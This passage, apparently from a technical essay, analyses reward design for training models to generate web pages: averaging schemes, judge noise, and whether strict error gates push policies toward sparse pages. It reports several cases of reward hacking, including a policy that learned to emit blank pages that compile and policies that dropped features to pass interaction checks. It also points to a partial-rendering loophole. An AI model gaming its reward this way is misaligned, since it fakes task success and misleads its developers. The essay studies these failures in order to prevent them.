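WebCompass calculates separate scores for whether a site runs, whether it meets the specification and how good it looks. Its overall score is a plain average of scores of this kind, but its comparison of programming frameworks combines them with a harmonic mean. For each of the four pages, the table combines the functional and visual scores both ways.

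| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averages | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Harmonic means | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |

The harmonic version ranks the working page above the broken one without a separate penalty for exceptions, and C still gets some credit for its other functions. It also lowers A's reward, because A's plain design makes its scores uneven too.

However, this result depends on how many points each item is worth, which is arbitrary. If each item were worth 5 points instead of 10, the zero would count as 1/5 and C's functional score would be 0.56. Its reward would then be 0.672, just above A's 0.667. For an item worth one point, a complete failure would count as full marks. Anyone using this formula as a reward should set the value of a failed item directly, instead of letting it depend on the points scale.

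Lei and colleagues also have rules for sites that fail partway:

| Failure | Running score | Functional score | Visual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build fails completely | Still scored | 0 | 0 |
| Some pages or components don't render | Reduced in proportion | Reachable parts only | Rendered parts only, or 0 if nothing is visible |
| Site crashes during use | Based on the first render | Untestable items get 0 | Based on the first render |

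If clicking "Book" crashed page C and the crash made three more functions untestable, four of the five items would get zero. The functional score would fall to 0.12 and the combined reward to 0.21. These low scores seem reasonable, since a visitor could do almost nothing on the page.

The rule for partial rendering is more lenient. If the booking section never appeared, its four functions would be unreachable and the functional score would exclude them. The remaining function works, so that score would be 1 and the combined reward could reach 0.92. The site would still lose points on the running score, but a reward without that score would favour a section that fails early over one that crashes later. This matters little in a benchmark, but a policy in training could learn to exploit it.

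The choice of average can change which model ranks higher. On WebCompass's editing tasks, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on 13 of 16 types of edit, yet Gemini 3 Pro scored higher when the benchmark calculated scores task by task. Lei and colleagues attribute the reversal to the harmonic mean, which penalised GPT-5.2's more uneven results. The benchmark's scores agree closely with human ratings (a Pearson correlation of 0.93 on generation tasks), but they don't report whether an ordinary average would agree less well.

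The agent that fills in the checklist would be too expensive for most training. Judging the page for one task costs about $4.66, so a batch of 64 pages costs nearly $300. The formula adds no cost and would work just as well with results from a simpler browser test.

### Gaps smaller than the judge's noise

This example treats the visual scores as exact, but a real judge's scores are noisy. The regrading noise of *WebCoder*'s judge is 0.074, almost four times the clean-log bonus of 0.02. This comparison is only rough because WebGen-R1 used a different judge.

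If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the difference between two single gradings has a standard deviation of about 0.105. If two pages deserve the same visual score but just one has a clean log, the clean page would get the higher reward only about 58% of the time with the bonus.

Noise can also reverse the ranking of close pages under the better-designed deductions. Page A leads C by only 0.05 in the last row of the first set of rewards, so noise would reverse them in about one group in three. It would almost never erase B's lead of 0.40 over C. Taking the median of three gradings would cut the reversals of A and C to about 3% if it reduced the noise as much as it did in *WebCoder*. WebCraftBench runs its final judge five times, drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. A designer could also raise the deduction for a dead main button to 0.60, which would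 widen A's lead to 0.25.

Changing the judge can have a larger effect than noise. When Liu, Zou and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini 3.7 Flash in WebCraftBench, the ranking of the 17 models hardly changed, but the range of their average visual scores grew from 26.8 to 44.2 points out of 100. If the visual gap between A and C grew by the same factor, from 0.35 to 0.58, the broken page would again come out ahead despite a deduction of 0.40. A new judge therefore needs new deductions even if it ranks pages the same way.

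## Whether strict gates lead to sparse pages

The four booking pages had fixed designs, but a model in training can also change how much it puts on a page. If any error forfeits the whole reward, and every chart, menu or form can cause an error, the safest page has few of these elements. A strict gate might therefore train a model to write sparse pages. This argument is easy to quantify, but there is much less evidence on whether it happens.

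### A model of the number of features

Suppose a page has n features, and each fails with probability p, independently of the others. The visual score is n/(n + 4), so four features earn 0.5, twelve earn 0.75, and each further feature adds less than the one before. An any-error gate pays this score only if nothing fails, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The expected reward is

G(n) = (1 − p)^n · n/(n + 4)

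With p = 0.05, each extra feature multiplies the chance of passing by 0.95, so the visual score must rise by about 5.3% to offset the added risk. It rises by 6.1% from six features to seven but only 4.8% from seven to eight, so the expected reward is highest at n = 7.

Now replace the gate with a deduction of 0.1 for each error. A page has pn errors on average, so the expected reward is

D(n) = n/(n + 4) − 0.1pn

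With p = 0.05, each feature carries an average penalty of 0.005. Adding another feature raises the visual score by more than that until the page has 24 features.

| Features | Gate, p = 0.05 | Deduction, p = 0.05 | Gate, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 18 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

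The gate encourages small pages less as the model becomes more reliable. At p = 0.01, the best number of features rises to 18 under the gate and 59 under the deduction, so the best page under the gate still has less than a third as many features. But the gap in visual score between the two pages shrinks from 0.22 to 0.12, because the later features add little.

The same bias toward small pages appears within a GRPO group. Suppose four pages in a group of eight have seven features and four have 24. At p = 0.05, a typical result is that three of the small pages and one of the large pages pass. The large page that passes gets an advantage of 1.45, each small page that passes gets 0.82, and each failure gets −0.98. The average advantage is therefore 0.37 for the small pages and −0.37 for the large ones, so the update makes small pages more likely even though the best page in the group was large.

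### What the model assumes

The model treats failures as independent, but many errors have a single cause that affects the whole page. If a wrong configuration file breaks 10% of pages regardless of size, the expected reward falls by 10% for every n, so the best number of features stays at seven.

Other failures depend on the total length of the code. *CogEvol* reports that on EE-Eval, the benchmark of interactive explanations, 79 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 127 pages ran without errors under a limit of about 10,000 output tokens, and 123 did when the limit was raised to 32,000, which removed the truncation. A gate combined with a tight token limit would strongly discourage long pages, and the simplest solution is to raise the limit. ReLook's length factor discourages long pages even when they have no errors.

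Features also differ in how often they fail. Adding an eighth feature to a page with seven raises the expected reward under the gate only if the new feature fails less than 4.5% of the time. Under the deduction, the limit is 30%. A gate would therefore push out difficult features, such as a live seat map, long before it pushed out a paragraph of text. The page could then look full in a screenshot but give the user little to do.

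The incentive also depends on how the visual score rises with the number of features. The formula n/(n + 4) gives most of the credit for the first few features. If the user instead asks for N features and the judge scores the share that is present, n/N, then with p = 0.05 the gate favours including every feature for any request of up to 19. A judge that checks the page against the request therefore removes much of the incentive to build sparse pages in ordinary cases, without any change to the gate.

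Finally, the model holds p fixed, although training is supposed to reduce it. A policy can raise its gated reward by writing fewer features or by writing them correctly, and arithmetic can't show which it will learn first.

The deduction isn't necessarily better either. At p = 0.05, a page with 24 features has 1.2 broken ones on average. If one of them is the "Book" button, the user would probably prefer the smaller page.

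### Blank pages from a reward without a judge

The sparsest pages come from a reward with no visual judge. In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write single-file React apps. Their full reward combines four signals: a large penalty if the app fails to compile or render, a linter score, one model's grade for the source code and another's for a screenshot. The linter score subtracts 0.5 for a fatal error, 0.1 for an ordinary error and 0.02 for a warning.

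One run kept only the compiler and linter signals. The compile rate (the share of test outputs that compile and render without errors) rose to about 74%, but visual quality stagnated and the policy learned to write apps that showed a blank page. The published example is a crop rotation planner that starts with a heading, two labelled number fields and a button, then turns into a string of unrelated words.

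This is what the feature model predicts when the visual score is removed. Additional code can cause errors and warnings but can never increase the reward, so the page with the highest reward is the smallest one that compiles. The result doesn't show what happens when a gate multiplies a visual score, because a blank page then gets little or no reward.

The compile check may also have been too lenient. The example contains unclosed attributes and stray text inside a tag, which a standard React build would normally reject. If so, some of the blank pages came from broken code that passed the check, and a stricter check would have helped.

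Adding the model that grades source code solved the problem. Yang and colleagues found that this judge was necessary and the screenshot judge was optional. The code judge isn't shown the page, but it is instructed to assess whether the code accomplishes the task, so an empty skeleton gets a low grade. With the judges added and the large penalty for failed builds still in place, the best model's compile rate exceeded 90%. The penalty therefore didn't force the policy into blank pages once another part of the reward gave credit for content. However, each configuration was trained only once, and nobody counted features.

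### Simple pages without a gate

Even without a gate, a reward can lead to simple pages. *WebUIProof* trained models with four versions of its reward, one with all the terms and three with a single term each. Training only on a browser agent's interaction tests gave the most successful interactions but visually simplistic pages. Training only on the visual score gave attractive pages that often didn't work.

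The interaction score probably explains the simple pages. During training, the agent finds the controls on the finished page, proposes actions and reports the share that succeeded. A page with two working buttons gets 1, while a page with eight working controls out of ten gets 0.8. If every control is equally reliable, adding more doesn't change the expected score, and adding a difficult one lowers it. The agent bases its tests on the page rather than the user's request, so a missing feature doesn't lower the score.

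The full reward is

r = 0.6·r_vision + 0.3·r_agent + 0.1·r_metrics + r_penalty

The r_metrics term adds small bonuses for richer code, such as code that has a non-trivial component structure or handles state and events. Its stated purpose is to discourage overly minimal outputs. The penalty term includes 0.2 for invalid output and 0.05 for using external images.

The effect of the richness bonus is unknown because no run removes it alone and the comparison of weights described earlier kept it at 0.1. One result suggests that the effect is weak. The run trained only on r_metrics produced pages that built reliably but lacked visual appeal and interactivity, so rewarding the structure of the code evidently doesn't guarantee a rich page.

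The visual judge may do more to keep pages full. Up to 2 of the 5 points in its rubric depend on how many interface components are visible. A page with one to three buttons or fields gets between 0.5 and 1 of these points, and a page with charts, tabs, filters and tables gets between 1.5 and 2. If the score is divided by five before weighting, the richer page gains about 0.12 in reward. But the judge scores only what is visible, so a broken filter earns as much as a working one.

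Training with all the terms raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the benchmark's interaction tests from 26.1% to 41.8%. Much of the gain came from a drop in failed builds, from 56.3% to 36.1%. Among the pages that built, accuracy rose from about 60% to 65%. Unlike the tests used in training, these come from a specification that lists the required elements, so a model that had learned to drop many features should have scored worse. The higher accuracy is therefore indirect evidence that the model didn't learn to do this, although the set of pages that built may differ before and after training.

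*Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* reports the same problem with a reward based on a model's judgement of played mini-games. The policy raised its interaction scores by simplifying the visual structure, leaving out features and keeping a few easily verified interactions. Aesthetics fell by ten points on the mini-games, but accuracy on WebGen-Bench rose from 48.8% to 52.2% in the same run. A test of ordinary websites can therefore miss this kind of simplification.

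Sparse pages alone are poor evidence that a gate caused them, because any reward that checks whether existing features work but gives little credit for having them can also produce sparse pages.

### Sparse examples from a data filter

*CogEvol* describes its own slide examples as "safe and sparse", but these were training data for a model to imitate and were not shaped by a reward. A slide entered the training set only if it followed the required format, rendered correctly and did well with a judge of content and layout. The accepted slides had 14.4 elements on average, and 68.5% had 16 or fewer.

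With such a filter, as with a gate, a page is less likely to pass the more features it has. Suppose a teacher model writes equal numbers of pages with 7 features and pages with 24, and each feature independently fails 5% of the time. About 70% of the small pages pass the filter but only 29% of the large ones, so large pages fall from half of the examples to about 30%. The policy then learns from the accepted examples that pages are usually small.

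Strict gates probably led to sparser slides to some extent, but the rejected slides have no published element count, so the teacher may have written sparse slides to begin with. The deployed models' outputs don't seem to have become sparser later. They averaged 17.4 elements on a set of 500 business requests, though those requests may have called for more content.

Filtering can also affect the reinforcement learning that follows, because GRPO can only reinforce pages that the policy writes. If imitation has made rich pages rare, GRPO will have few of them to reinforce, even if the reward strongly favours them. A designer can avoid this by filtering within each level of complexity and generating more attempts for difficult requests, so that the accepted examples keep the original mix of simple and complex pages.

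### Gated training that improved pages

Several systems improved while using a gate. WebGen-R1 raised both its appearance and functional scores, ReLook its benchmark score, and CogEvol its overall score for interactive pages. So not every gate makes pages worse, but these gates mostly let a page with a broken feature pass as long as it builds or renders. The feature model predicts little harm from such gates. If only one error in ten is serious enough to trigger the gate, the relevant failure rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the best number of features rises from seven to 26.

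CogEvol has a rule that rejects pages on which no control responds, so pages with more controls are less likely to fail it. If each control fails independently 5% of the time, the rule rejects 5% of pages with one control and 0.25% of pages with two.

There is also no sign that this gate made the model's style plainer. Training on interactive pages slightly lowered the quality of the same model's slides. For the smaller model, the drop was 1.7 points with the gate and the probe, and 4.0 points under the old reward. For the larger model, it was 1.1 points under both. The smaller model's difference could be noise, but if the gate encouraged sparse pages, we would expect a larger drop with it.

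*WebGen-R1* comes closest to testing strictness. Jiang and colleagues varied the bonus for a clean log, and larger bonuses generally went with lower aesthetic scores. This fits the argument that strict gates lead to sparse pages, but a bonus isn't a gate, and a page can score lower on aesthetics without having fewer features.

Shorter code is ambiguous for a similar reason. Chi and colleagues trained two policies whose code differed in length by 35.7%, but most of that difference may be padding. Removing unused styles or repeated functions shortens the code without taking anything away from the user.

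A brief search found no experiment that varies how strict a gate is and counts the features on the resulting pages. One may well exist, but the question remains open here. A direct test would start several runs from the same model and change only the gate. One run would reject pages that don't render, another would reject pages with any uncaught exception, and a third would reject pages with any console error. The evaluation would count both how many requested features are present and how many work, because a strict gate could reduce the first number while raising the second. The feature model predicts a larger difference between the runs for a weak model than for a reliable one.

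### Ways to keep pages from becoming sparse

The simplest remedy is to narrow the gate, so that the reward is zero only if a page doesn't render or its main function doesn't work, and other errors incur small deductions. This removes most of the incentive to keep pages simple, but the deductions must be large enough that the policy still learns to avoid those errors.

A checklist of requested features addresses the cause more directly. If the user asks for a search box and the page has none, the page should fail that item, just as it would if the search box were broken. WebVibe's site checks and WebGrader's test contracts already work this way. But the checklist has to be fairly complete. *WebUIProof* found that tests for free-form prompts exercised only about 31% of the required interface elements, while tests paired with its structured specifications exercised 97%. With the first kind of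 test, a policy could leave out most of the page without lowering its functional score.

Richness bonuses are easier to add but also easier to exploit. A bonus for each component trains the policy to write more components, whether or not the user asked for them, much as the Qwen team's static judges encouraged longer code. A richness bonus, if used, should count only features that the user requested and that respond when operated, which makes it almost the same as a checklist.

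Comparing each page with a reference page avoids having to define richness. In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, the penalty for looking worse than the reference covers layout, visual hierarchy and completeness. Looking better earns no bonus, so padding a page beyond the reference gains nothing. The quality of the reference matters. When the untrained model supplied the references, the aesthetic score recovered at first, but several results got worse later in training. References from GPT-5.5 kept the gains comparatively stable. A screenshot comparison still can't detect a missing function that leaves no visible gap.

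Another approach is to penalize the code that failed, instead of spreading the penalty over the whole page as standard GRPO does. Yang and colleagues give tokens on a faulty line an extra penalty, and tokens one, two and three lines away in either direction get 75%, 50% and 25% of it. The compile rate passed 80% by step 40, while ordinary GRPO with the same page-level signals approached that level only near step 90. The screenshots also won most comparisons with those from the ordinary GRPO run. A line penalty could still train a policy to leave the feature out, but it creates less incentive to drop the rest of the page.

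The mini-game reward instead protects code that worked. When an action succeeds, the browser records which functions ran. If the page gets a negative advantage, the tokens in those functions get a smaller share of that penalty, with as little as half the weight of other tokens before rescaling. Adding this to the reward with GPT-5.5 references raised functionality on mini-games from 58.2 to 63.2 and aesthetics from 82.3 to 87.5. Both scores rose, so there was no trade-off between working pages and rich ones, although the experiment didn't include a strict gate.

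Training only on the best of several attempts also makes pages with many features less risky. *WebUIProof* generates three candidates for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the goal is to maximize the expected reward of the best of three, the optimal number of features under the any-error gate at p = 0.05 rises from seven to 12. The policy may then continue to write pages that fail often, since the update excludes the failed attempts.

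A designer could also start with deductions and tighten the gate as the model improves. The feature model gives a rough rule for when to do this. The any-error gate favours 24 features only once the failure rate per feature falls to about 0.6%, at which point 87% of such pages pass. Tightening the gate much earlier would push the policy back towards smaller pages. The 87% figure is only a starting point, because it depends on the assumed visual score and none of the training runs described here tightens its gate this way. As a precaution, the designer could track the number of working requested features after each change and loosen the gate again if that number falls.
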